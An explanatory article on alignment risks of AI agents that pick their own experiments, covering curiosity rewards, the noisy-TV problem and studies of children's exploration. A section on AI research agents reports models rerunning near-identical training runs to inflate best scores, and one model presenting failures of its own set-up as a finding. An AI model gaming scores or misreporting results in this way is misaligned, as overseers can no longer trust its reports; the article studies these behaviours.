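# Alignment risks of AI agents that choose their own experiments and what to learn

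## What it means for an agent to choose its own experiments

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes what follows and acts again. In most machine learning, an engineer instead collects a body of data, and an algorithm adjusts a model until it fits. Some agents gather their own data by acting, and a few of them choose their actions partly to learn. A *self-directed learner* is an agent whose own choices determine what data it learns from. An *experiment* is an action that the agent takes at least partly to learn from its outcome. AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Self-directed learners matter to this field because their designers no longer pick the training data, which is one of the usual ways to shape what a system learns.

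### Fixed data and chosen data

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes supervised learning, the standard case of learning from fixed data. A learner receives a list of pairs, each made of an instance (such as a photograph) and an outcome (such as the label "cat"). The pairs are usually assumed to be independent draws from one probability distribution, which the learner does not know. The learner chooses, from a set of candidate rules, the one with the smallest average error on the list. The rule is useful if its error on new draws is also small. Nothing the learner does changes which pair comes next, so if the list contains no photographs of cats at night, it has no way to learn what they look like.

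By contrast, a robot in a building affects what data it collects. If it never opens a certain door, it collects no data about the room behind it, and opening the door may change everything it records afterward. What it sees at noon depends on what it did in the morning, so its observations are not independent. Two copies of the same program, with slightly different luck in the first hour, can end the day with different data and therefore different models.

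Active learning lies between these two. The algorithm chooses its data by picking which unlabelled examples a person should label next, but labelling a photograph does not change it, whereas a robot that opens a door to find out what is behind it also changes its surroundings.

### Reward for the task and reward for learning

Most research on agents of this kind uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal description. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number to that transition. The agent receives the number but doesn't see the function that produced it. The agent's *policy* is its rule for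 picking an action in each state, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, because a reward i steps away is multiplied by γ^i, where γ is a constant no greater than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37.

The *task reward*, which researchers call extrinsic reward, is the score a designer gives an agent for doing its job. It is often zero for almost everything the agent does, which makes it hard to learn from. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot sits among objects, with a ball beyond its reach. The robot's hand can push a joystick that steers a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. Suppose an engineer rewards the robot in proportion to the ball's forward speed. Nearly every random sequence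 of motor commands then earns exactly zero, since most do not even bring the arm into contact with the joystick. Reinforcement learning works by comparing the rewards of slightly different behaviours, so it cannot improve the robot's behaviour when those rewards are all zero.

One remedy is a *curiosity reward*, a score the agent computes for itself from what it sees or learns (intrinsic reward, in the research literature). The word "curiosity" implies nothing about feelings; it names one term in a sum. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the sum in its common form, which in plainer notation is

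r = r_task + β·r_curiosity

where β is a number that sets how much the curiosity reward weighs. Suppose the exit of a maze pays a task reward of 1, every other step pays 0, and a step into an unfamiliar corridor earns a curiosity reward of 0.4. Leave discounting aside. With β = 0.05 the step contributes 0.02, so fifty such steps are worth as much as the exit. With β = 1, three of them are worth more than the exit. With β = 0 the agent is back to wandering until it happens on the way out.

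Many agents compute a curiosity reward using a *world model*, the part of the agent that predicts what will follow from an action. The agent observes its situation, acts, and compares what it then sees with the model's prediction. It stores each episode in memory and periodically retrains the model on these episodes. The agent can earn its curiosity reward for the size of the prediction error, for reaching places it has rarely been, or for improvement in the model, and these lead to quite different behaviour. For example, an agent rewarded for error can get stuck at a source of pure randomness because it keeps producing prediction errors, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

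### Ignorance and noise

Whether an experiment is worth running depends on why its outcome is uncertain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast asking whether a tossed coin will come up heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the word and has no way to predict the toss. *Reducible uncertainty* (epistemic uncertainty) is ignorance that more data would remove, and *irreducible noise* (aleatoric uncertainty) is randomness that no amount of data makes predictable. A single forecast can involve both. In an example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman take from Kull and Flach, a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% on so little data that the estimate itself is uncertain.

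An agent might face a box with three levers, A, B and C, each with its own lamp. It can push any lever up or down, so it has six possible actions. After each push, it sees whether that lever's lamp lights.

- Lamp A always lights, whichever way the lever goes.
- Lamp B lights for one direction only, always the same one, and at first the agent does not know which.
- Lamp C lights at random half the time, and the direction makes no difference.

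Before anyone has touched the box, B and C look alike. If B is equally likely to work in either direction, an upward push of either lever has a one-half chance of lighting the lamp. If the agent knows that B works in one direction only, it can tell which from whether the lamp lights after a single push. Without that knowledge, it would need a few more pushes to be confident. After a thousand pushes of C, the best forecast is still one half. B is therefore like the Swahili word, which the agent can learn, while C remains as unpredictable as the coin.

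Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the setting, which can change. In their example, two classes of data points overlap when the learner has one measurement of each point, so some points can't be classified with certainty, but the classes separate cleanly when it has a second measurement. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the vocabulary of physicists with that of machine-learning researchers, notes that the latter usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty in a trained model's parameters, which is narrower than ignorance in general. In the box example, C is unlearnable because no hidden timer governs the lamp. If there were a timer, and the agent could open the box and watch it, C would be learnable.

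The agent also isn't told which kind of lever is which. After eight pushes, a mixed record of lit and dark could come from a random process, like a coin flip, or from a regular pattern too complicated for the agent's current world model. Hou and colleagues call telling the two apart "extremely challenging", and much of the technical work on artificial curiosity tries to do it.

### Degrees of self-direction

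Any reinforcement-learning agent influences its own data, since its actions affect what it observes. In an ordinary agent this influence is a by-product, because the agent isn't designed to choose actions based on what it would learn from them. Agents can also have greater control over their own learning, and it helps to distinguish three degrees of that control.

At the lowest level, the agent chooses actions that inform it. The designer sets the task, and the agent favours actions that improve its knowledge while it pursues that task. It need not represent any goal of its own. A maze-solver with a curiosity reward is one example. Colas and colleagues describe knowledge-based motivation, which rewards the agent for the mismatch between what it meets and what it expected (or, in some versions, for the match). Engineers often add this as an auxiliary reward in environments where task rewards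 are rare.

An agent has a greater degree of choice if it chooses its own goals or experiments. Colas and colleagues call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates and pursues its own goals. They define a goal as a compact description of what to bring about, together with a function that measures progress towards it. For the robot with the joystick, the description might be a target position for the stick, and the function might measure how close the stick came to it. In the experiment Oudeyer reports, the robot set itself many such goals and spent its time on those where it was improving most, regardless of what the engineer wanted. Practising hand movements led it by accident to the joystick, then to the crane, and within a few hours to the ball.

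An agent can have many goals without choosing any of them. Colas and colleagues also describe agents that can pursue any of a thousand targets but receive each one, along with its reward function, from an engineer. An autotelic agent computes the reward itself, and the engineer influences its goals only by setting the rule the agent uses to produce and select them.

At the greatest of the three degrees, an agent chooses what it is trained on. The robot and the maze-solver both learn by a procedure someone else designed. Hou and colleagues' algorithm, for example, stores every observed transition in memory and updates the world model after a fixed number of steps, and the agent can't change either rule. An agent with control over its training material could decide which records to learn from and which to discard, or write practice tasks for itself. Those decisions would change its policy,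 which would then determine its next decisions about training.

An agent can have one kind of say without the others. For example, it can choose experiments without a curiosity reward, as the most capable agents that run experiments in late 2026 do. These agents are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, working on research problems. Curiosity rewards remain mainly a research tool for robots and for simulated worlds such as the mazes and Atari games in which Hou and colleagues tested theirs.

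In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested how well language models do when they choose their own experiments. It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong baseline with it. The models came up with the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and decided what to try next, with no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique that human researchers had published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the published technique's gains on a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would raise their best scores,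 and the transcripts show that both recognised this effect.

Newer models have other weaknesses as experimenters. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the work of Epoch's own staff and found that they could propose promising research directions but were poor at turning them into feasible experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study in which it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned none, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November 2026, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capabilities index.

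The value of an experiment depends on what the agent learns from it, and an agent that mistakes a flaw in its own set-up for a result, as GPT-6 Astra did, learns something false. These models have considerable freedom to choose experiments but are not very good at choosing them. Their skill may catch up. Owen and Bye judge that recent models score far better on such work than models from a year earlier would have.

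### What changes for alignment

*Reward specification* means writing down a reward so that an agent pursuing it brings about what the designer wants. This is hard even when the reward has a single term. Oudeyer imagines an infant who wants a box of sweets on top of the kitchen furniture and measures success by the distance between hand and box. That measure counts stretching an arm upwards as progress and going to fetch a chair as a step back. A curiosity reward adds a term that depends on what the agent already knows, so the same push of lever B may earn something one day and nothing the next. The designer then has to work out for which values of β, if any, an agent that maximises the sum will still do the job.

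Experiments also affect the world. A *side effect* is a change to the world that the agent's objective neither required nor measured. Suppose lever B, besides lighting a lamp, closed a valve in another part of the building. An agent whose curiosity reward depended only on the lamps would register only the lamp. Some side effects cannot be undone, and an agent that does not yet know what a lever does cannot know whether pulling it will cause one of these.

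Letting an agent choose its own experiments also limits how well anyone can predict its behaviour. An engineer who trains a model on fixed data can at least inspect the data beforehand, but a self-directed learner's data do not exist until it has acted, and chance events early on can steer what it tries later. Its behaviour need not be arbitrary, though. Oudeyer reports that a curious robot, placed on a play mat with a few objects, learned in a recognisable order over repeated runs, with real differences between runs. A designer might therefore forecast the usual order of learning and still be wrong about a particular robot.

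## How children choose what to try

Young children also direct their own learning. A one-year-old chooses which objects to bang or drop, and those choices determine what evidence the child gets. Psychologists study these choices by showing children something puzzling, handing it over and recording what they do next. They have found that children often try things that would settle an open question, but not reliably, and mostly in settings that adults have made safe and simple.

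### When an outcome is informative

An experiment can settle a question only if it has an *informative outcome*, a result that depends on which hypothesis is true. *Where science starts* (Cook, Goodman and Schulz, 2011) gives the example of a door that won't unlock. If someone changes both the key and its position at once and the door opens, they won't know which change worked. Changing only the key tests whether the key was the problem.

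Cook and colleagues also give a formula for how much a learner should expect to learn from an action. In plainer notation, the expected information gain of an action A is

EIG(A) = U − Σ P(D | A) · U_D

where U is the learner's present uncertainty about the hypotheses, U_D is the uncertainty that would remain after outcome D, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Uncertainty here means entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the hypotheses. It is 1 bit for two equally likely hypotheses and 0 for certainty. If each outcome has the same probability whichever hypothesis is true, the learner's beliefs stay where they were and the gain is zero. In the box with three levers, a first push of lever B gains 1 bit if the learner already knows that B works in one direction only. A push of lever C gains nothing once the learner knows that its lamp lights at random.

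To use the formula, a learner must know what it is uncertain about and what each available action would reveal. A child who knows only the first might keep returning to a puzzling toy with no idea how to test it.

### Levers and beads

Schulz and Bonawitz (2007), in *Serious fun*, tested whether children return to such a toy at all. They showed 64 preschoolers (mean age 57 months) a red box with two levers that made a toy duck and a straw puppet pop up in the middle. With 16 of the children, the experimenter always pressed one lever at the same moment as the child pressed the other, so the child could not tell which lever raised which toy. The other 48, in three control groups, also saw each lever work alone. The experimenter then put the red box next to a new yellow one and left the child to play for 60 seconds.

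Children usually prefer a new toy, but those who had seen only the ambiguous evidence played longer with the familiar red box. Two of the control groups played longer with the new box, and the third divided its time about evenly. Of the 16 children with ambiguous evidence, 12 pressed each lever separately at some point, which was enough to work out the mechanism. Schulz and Bonawitz did not test whether the children worked it out.

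Those 12 children may not have been trying to isolate anything. Cook and colleagues point out that a child who simply does more things with a puzzling toy is more likely to press one lever alone. Their own experiments distinguish between these explanations, using a machine that lit up and played music when certain beads sat on it. Sixty preschoolers, about four and a half years old on average, first watched the experimenter put four beads on the machine one at a time. All four beads set off the machine for 20 of the children, but only two did for the other 40. Every child then saw two new pairs of beads set off the machine. One pair could be snapped apart, and the other was glued together.

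Suppose half of all beads work, meaning they set off a machine. If a pair sets off the machine, three hypotheses are equally likely: both beads work, only the first does, or only the second does. Testing the pair again gives the learner no information, since the machine will light up under all three. Testing one bead alone gives 0.92 bits. If 95% of beads work, the same test gives only 0.28 bits, because the learner can already guess the result.

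The children's choices fitted this pattern. One of the 20 who had seen every bead work separated the pair and tested both beads, compared with 19 of the 40 who had seen only some beads work. Uncertainty made this test more common without making the children's play more varied overall. The average child did about four of the seven kinds of action that the researchers counted, and the groups did not differ on this measure.

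In a second experiment, 40 other children had only the glued pair. Nine of the 20 who had seen only some beads work stood the pair on end, so that a single bead touched the machine, and then tried the other end. Only one of the 20 who had seen every bead work did so. Nobody had shown the children how to do this, and it had not at first occurred to the researchers. The test was a good one given what the children believed, although they were wrong about the mechanism. The experimenter controlled the machine with a hidden switch, and while the switch was on, anything that pressed on the machine would have set it off.

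In both experiments, more than half of the children who had something to find out did not run the test. Cook and colleagues expected children's experiments to be noisy, and think a few more variables would easily make the task too hard for them. They don't know whether the children already understood the value of testing one bead at a time or learned it during the session.

### Surprise and explanation

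What infants do with an object depends on what they have just seen it do. *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (Stahl and Feigenson, 2015) reports four experiments. In the last, 40 eleven-month-old infants each watched one of four short events, with ten infants per event. In one event, a toy rolled behind a screen towards a wall and appeared on the far side of the wall, as if it had passed through. In another, a toy slid off the edge of a surface and stayed in mid-air. The other two events looked similar but ended normally. Each infant then had 60 seconds with the toy from the event and a new toy.

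Infants who had seen a toy do something apparently impossible preferred that toy, while the other infants had no preference. Those who had seen a toy pass through a wall tended to bang it, which can show whether it is solid, and those who had seen one hover tended to drop it, which can show whether it falls. The overall pattern was clear (p = 0.004, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least this strong about four times in a thousand). But each group had ten infants, and the separate comparison for dropping just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056).

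Surprise affected learning as well as play. In the earlier experiments, the researchers taught infants that a toy made a certain sound, such as a squeak. The infants learned this only if that toy had just done something impossible. Ten infants who saw one toy do something impossible and were then taught about another showed no sign of learning the second toy's sound.

Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, tested whether infants still prefer to explore a surprising toy after seeing an explanation for what it did. They first repeated the wall event with 46 infants. In 30 seconds of play, infants who had seen the toy pass through the wall spent 3.8 seconds longer on it than on a new toy, compared with 0.1 seconds for those who had seen the wall stop it. Another 20 infants saw the toy pass through the wall, and then the experimenter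 turned the wall round to reveal a large hole. These infants showed no preference for that toy. A repeat with 20 more gave a similar result, although the difference from the infants who had no explanation was only marginal (p = 0.05). Across the two groups, infants who looked longer at the hole played less with the toy. If the effect holds up, infants start exploring an object because it surprised them and stop once they have an explanation.

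The infants' behavior may be less sophisticated than these results suggest. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* suggests that an unexpected change may prompt infants to try many varied actions, from which they gradually select the ones that tell them more. That account fits poorly with Stahl and Feigenson's finding that infants banged or dropped objects depending on what they had seen, and did so within a minute. But Perez and Feigenson acknowledge that such infants may have been trying to make the strange event happen again, rather than looking for its cause. The method itself is also disputed. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, developmental psychologists remain divided over whether visual features alone can explain why infants look longer at "impossible" events.

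### Difficulty, progress and noise

A learner also has to decide how long to stay with something. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) measured when 42 infants, aged seven and eight months, looked away from animations of a box. The box opened repeatedly, sometimes with a toy inside and sometimes empty. A simple statistical model counted what had happened so far and gave each possible next event a probability p. The researchers defined the event's complexity as −log₂ p, in bits. For example, if the toy has appeared four times out of four, another appearance has a probability of 5/6 and a complexity of 0.26 bits, and an empty box has a probability of 1/6 and a complexity of 2.6 bits.

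The infants were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very improbable, and least likely when its probability was about 0.42 (around 1.25 bits). The effect was small (p = 0.049), but it was larger in a second experiment with 30 infants and three boxes. Kidd and colleagues conclude that infants avoid attending to what they already know and what is too complex to learn.

Their first experiment supports only part of that conclusion. After the first opening, chance alone decided whether the toy appeared. A box that held the toy half the time would settle at about 1 bit of information per opening, close to the level that held infants' attention best, although the infants could learn nothing about it except that the odds were one-half. Their preference for middling predictability is therefore compatible with watching randomness that they could not learn to predict.

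Older children adjust their effort to how hard a question is. In Siegel, Magid and colleagues (2021), *Children's exploratory play tracks the discriminability of hypotheses*, 96 children aged four to eight saw two tubes holding different numbers of marbles. The experimenter hid the marbles from one tube in a box, and the child could shake the box for as long as they liked before guessing which tube it was. The researchers measured how easy two numbers l and m are to tell apart by

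d′ = |log l − log m| / σ

where σ stands for the noise in the child's hearing. On this scale, eight marbles against two is nearly five times as easy as eight against six. Across 16 pairs of numbers, the average time spent exploring tracked difficulty very closely, with a correlation of 0.95. It did not depend on how many marbles were actually in the box.

Siegel and colleagues take this as a sign that children compare the sound they hear with one they imagine, but concede that a simple rule about the two numbers, such as their ratio, also fits these data well. Such a rule has more trouble explaining an experiment with different objects. Sixteen children, four and a half years old on average, had to choose between two boxes to find a shiny pencil. Both boxes held one, so they made the same sound when shaken. The children knew only that the first box held either a shiny pencil or a plain one,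 and the second either a shiny pencil or a small pillow. Thirteen chose the second box, where the rattle ruled out a pillow.

It was possible to tell every pair of marbles apart. A learner whose only rule was to spend more time on harder questions would never leave a question it could not answer. It could avoid this by staying only while it made *learning progress*, which is the fall in its prediction error over a period of learning. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that adults track their progress when they choose freely among several learning activities. Tracking progress would help people give up on activities they cannot learn while still drawing them to hard ones that they can. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues,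 2022) studied how people chose among several environments, each with a noisy but learnable sequence of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment where they were making more progress. When they moved, they chose the next one partly by the progress they expected and partly by how new it looked.

These findings are less specific than they sound, because the theory that the brain computes learning progress allows for several ways of computing it, and evidence for any of them would count as confirmation. *The Curious U* (2025) points out that learning progress began as a practical method for artificial agents, and that Kaplan and Oudeyer later proposed that the human brain computes it too.

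People may also be less resistant to noise than the idea of learning progress suggests. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments in which human exploration fitted novelty, surprise, information gain, progress or control. Gruaz and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the best thing to be curious about depends on the environment. Their evidence for novelty includes a 2025 study by Modirshanechi and colleagues. *Novelty* means how rarely someone has met a situation before, regardless of what it teaches. A tossed coin soon loses its novelty because it has only two faces. A screen that shows random pictures from a huge collection stays novel, although nobody can learn to predict the next picture. To the extent that novelty guides people, such a screen should hold their attention for longer than what they learn from it justifies.

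### Paying for evidence

Most of these tasks had no penalty for exploring, but Liquin and Gopnik (2022) added one in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*. Players saw 16 blocks, one at a time, each with black or white spots or stripes. They could put each block on a machine or put it away, and they learned nothing about the blocks they put away. Three of the four kinds of block set off the machine and earned the player a sticker (or, for adults, a star worth two cents). If a player tried the fourth kind, such as white stripes, they lost two stickers or stars.

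Cautious players can miss the correct rule in this game. A player who loses two stickers on a white striped block may decide that all white blocks are bad and stop trying them. This player will never find out that white spotted blocks are good. Liquin and Gopnik call this a "learning trap", and most adults fell into it. In a first study of 42 adults, 10% ended with the correct rule and 69% with a simpler, wrong one based on colour or pattern alone.

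A first study of children gave much better results, but the researchers excluded 31 children whose answers contradicted what they had seen. A later study gives a fairer comparison because it applied the same criteria to 64 children and 45 adults.

| | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good blocks tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to be bad | 76% | 29% | 6% |
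| Average stickers or stars at the end | 8.75 | 10.53 | 11.16 |

The odds of learning the correct rule instead of a simpler one were about ten times as high for the youngest children as for adults, and more than three times as high for the six- and seven-year-olds. The children understood the risk; 95% could say that a bad block meant losing two stickers. Their early guesses about which blocks were bad resembled the adults', but they were more willing to try a block they expected to be bad.

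Liquin and Gopnik then gave 64 children aged four and five, and 70 adults, a fixed set of blocks to test instead of letting them choose. When the set included all four kinds of block, 59% of the children and 43% of the adults found the correct rule. When it left out the kind that a cautious player would avoid, only 16% and 6% did. Most of the original gap between children and adults therefore came from which blocks they had chosen to test, and there was little sign that they reasoned differently about the evidence.

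What the youngest children learned barely increased the number of stickers they finished with. Everyone started with four stickers, so a player who tried every block would have finished with eight. The four- and five-year-olds averaged only slightly more than that. Children also did not reliably apply the rule to blocks with a new background colour. The adults played online and the children in person, so age was not the only difference between the groups.

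Children sometimes make an effort that gains them no information. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, found that four- and five-year-olds go to needless effort when they fetch or search for things in play, though the same children act efficiently when the task is not a game. It is also unclear whether exploration generally narrows with age. *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* (2025) describes conflicting findings. Meder and colleagues found that random exploration decreases between the ages of four and nine, while Pelz and Kidd found that older children's play is more varied and that younger children repeat themselves. Different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Meder and colleagues modelled choices on a grid of hidden rewards. Pelz and Kidd, in *The elaboration of exploratory play* (2020), scored play by how far a description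 of the child's actions could be compressed, with repetitive, easily compressed play scoring low.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Adults had done much of the experimental work before any of these children began, by choosing a few candidate causes and putting only those on a table. In the bead study, the experimenter also wondered aloud what made the machine go. A child at home has to notice that there is a question and then guess which of many things might matter. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that informative actions are probably less obvious in everyday life.

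The toys were also more predictable than the real world. The duck always popped up when its lever went down, and a bead that worked once worked every time. No child had to decide whether a machine was random or just complicated, which is the problem lever C presents and a hard one for artificially curious agents. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how children would handle that problem.

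The sessions were short, often 60 seconds or less, and many of the children were visiting museums. Schulz and Bonawitz note that a science museum is particularly likely to encourage exploratory play. None of the children's experiments could do any harm. Each bad block in Liquin and Gopnik's game lost a child only two stickers, and in their first study of children, every child went home with four stickers, whatever their score.

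### The protected conditions of childhood

Outside the laboratory, too, children explore under conditions that limit the damage. They have little strength, so an eleven-month-old who bangs a toy on a tray to find out whether the toy is solid doesn't break the tray. Adults also supervise them. A parent decides which objects are within reach, moves the knives to a high shelf and can usually stop a toddler from reaching the stairs. This protection lasts for years, during which other people provide food and shelter even if a child plays a game badly, as many of the four-year-olds in Liquin and Gopnik's study did.

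Any learner has to divide its time between exploring, which may help it later, and exploiting what it already knows. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020) argues that childhood helps resolve this tension by setting aside a stage of life for exploration. It also describes young children as noisy, unfocused and impulsive, yet remarkably effective learners. Liquin and Gopnik add that most algorithms for this trade-off also explore heavily at first and less as they learn.

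An engineer who models a machine on a child can copy the child's curiosity without copying these conditions. Four- and five-year-olds often tried blocks that they expected to be bad, and they learned a good deal while losing only a few stickers. An industrial robot arm, or a program that can delete files, could do expensive damage on its first day if it followed the same policy. Supervision is also harder, because a program can take thousands of actions before anyone reads the log, whereas a parent can see what a toddler is about to do.

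Engineers can supply some of the missing protection by letting an agent practise in a simulation, limiting the force of its motors or keeping it on an isolated computer. But an agent does not automatically become more cautious as it gains power. People grow stronger over many years, and the adults in Liquin and Gopnik's game were also far less willing than the youngest children to try something they expected to go wrong. An agent can move from a simulation to real equipment in an afternoon and be just as willing to experiment as before.

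## Rewarding surprise, and the noisy-TV problem

Infants who have just seen a toy appear to pass through a wall tend to pick it up and bang it. Engineers can give an artificial agent a similar preference for surprise by giving it a curiosity reward that grows with its world model's prediction error. Agents trained this way have learned to play video games without receiving any score, but they have also run into the noisy-TV problem.

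### Prediction error as a reward

One of the earliest accounts comes from Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. A controller picks the agent's actions, and after each one it receives a reward for the mismatch between the world model's prediction and the next observation. If the mismatch is the squared error, the reward is

r = ½‖x − x̂‖²

where x is the observation as a list of numbers, x̂ is the prediction, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the differences.

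Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the controller to seek situations that the model predicts badly. The model also learns from those situations, so its errors shrink, the reward falls and the controller moves on to something else. Schmidhuber describes the controller as getting "bored". The reward was therefore meant to exclude whatever the model could already predict. Many earlier systems trained their world models on random actions, and so spent much of their time on situations the models could already predict.

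The same paper points out that if part of the environment is inherently unpredictable, the model keeps making mistakes there, and the controller keeps collecting rewards although the model has nothing left to learn. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. Schmidhuber (2010) lists the two as separate designs, one from 1990 that rewards error and one from 1991 that rewards improvement. Researchers therefore knew about the noisy-TV problem long before anyone built a large agent that had it.

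### Why noise keeps paying

The flaw follows from the formula. Suppose an observation is x = g + ε, where g is the part that the situation and the action determine, and ε is noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If the noise is independent of the prediction, the expected squared error is

E‖x − x̂‖² = ‖g − x̂‖² + σ²

Learning can reduce the first term, which is the model's own error, but it doesn't change the second, which is the variance of the noise.

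In the box with three levers, a lit lamp counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. Lamp C lights at random half the time, so g is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. A model that wrongly predicts 0.8 has an expected error of 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. After many pushes it predicts 0.5, and the error settles at 0.25. Lamp B has no noise. An agent that does not yet know which direction works predicts 0.5 and also has an error of 0.25, but only until it learns the direction.

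A more general measure of surprise is −log₂ p bits, which Kidd and colleagues used to score events for infants. Here, p is the probability the world model gave to what happened. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines its curiosity reward this way, but in practice uses a squared error. Suppose the agent knows how lamps A and C behave, and knows that B works in only one direction.

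- A push of lever A always earns 0 bits.
- The first push of lever B earns 1 bit, and later pushes earn nothing.
- Every push of lever C earns 1 bit.

After a thousand pushes of each lever, the total reward is 0 bits from A, 1 from B and 1,000 from C. An agent that maximises this reward stays at C. If it started without knowing how the lamps behave, it would briefly get a little more reward from A and B while it learned.

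A better world model does not solve this problem, because once the model is perfect, C is the only lever that still gives any reward. Burda and colleagues point out that the expected reward under a perfect model is the entropy of the outcome, so the agent seeks out whatever is most random. They add that the problem can also arise without true randomness, if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple for its subject, or the agent can't observe a cause, such as a hidden timer behind lamp C.

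### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

One response is to change what the world model has to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, consider an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the image would watch the leaves forever. Pathak and colleagues wanted the reward to cover only things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else.

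Their agent computes the reward in four steps:

1. An encoder, φ, turns each image into a list of 288 numbers called features.
2. An *inverse model* receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the encoder and the inverse model together to improve these guesses.
3. A *forward model* receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.
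4. The agent earns a reward for the forward model's error.

The formula is

r = (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next image, φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of its features, and η sets the scale. The moving leaves give no clue to the agent's last action, so training gives the encoder no reason to represent them.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms built on the video game *Doom*. The only task reward was 1, given for finding a vest at least 270 steps from the start. An agent without a curiosity reward never learned to find it. Agents with one did, whether the reward came from errors in predicting features or the whole image. When the researchers replaced 40% of every image with white noise, the agent that predicted features still learned the task, while the one that predicted images struggled. The researchers ran each method only three times, but the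 difference matches the theory's prediction.

This test suited the method well because the patch of noise was unrelated to the agent's actions. The features help much less against noise that the agent can switch on.

### Games without a score, and a maze with a television

Burda and colleagues trained agents with surprise as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents afterwards. Agents using Pathak and colleagues' features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a network with fixed random weights did so in 70%.

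In *Breakout*, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict, so the agent scored points as a by-product of making the game less predictable. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, but the agent still learned to stay alive, because losing the last life restored the original wall, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once found 11 levels. When two curious agents played each other at *Pong*, their rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

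These results depend heavily on how people design games. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers arrange levels so that a player who makes progress keeps meeting new things, which means that seeking new things also raises the score. Where it doesn't, curiosity can fail to help or even do harm. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than an agent acting at random. Success at these games is therefore weak evidence that curiosity would serve a designer's purpose in settings that aren't arranged this way.

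The researchers did not notice agents fixating on noise in any of the games, so they built an environment to test for it. They started with a nine-room maze where the agent received a task reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from its starting point. The agent never found that room with the task reward alone, but it usually learned to get there every time when the researchers added a curiosity reward. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

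With both kinds of features, the television's main effect in this maze was to slow learning drastically. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when training ran long enough. Defining curiosity as surprise does give the wrong reward in environments with irreducible randomness, but an agent that also has a task reward may still learn the task. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) therefore goes too far when it asserts that the definition fails in any such environment.

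### A question with a fixed answer

A second method from 2018 replaces the prediction problem altogether. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

- The model has seen few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks necessary information, or is too simple.
- Training has failed to find the best version of the model.

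Only the first, reducible uncertainty, is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation (RND) is meant to remove the second and third.

It uses two neural networks. The *target* network starts with random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). These numbers have no useful meaning. The *predictor* network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers, and the agent earns its remaining error:

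r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f̂(x) is the predictor's output. The agent no longer has to predict what will happen next. The target network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the answer contains no noise, and engineers can make the predictor large enough to learn it. Neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs like those they trained on, so the remaining error indicates how unfamiliar an observation is.

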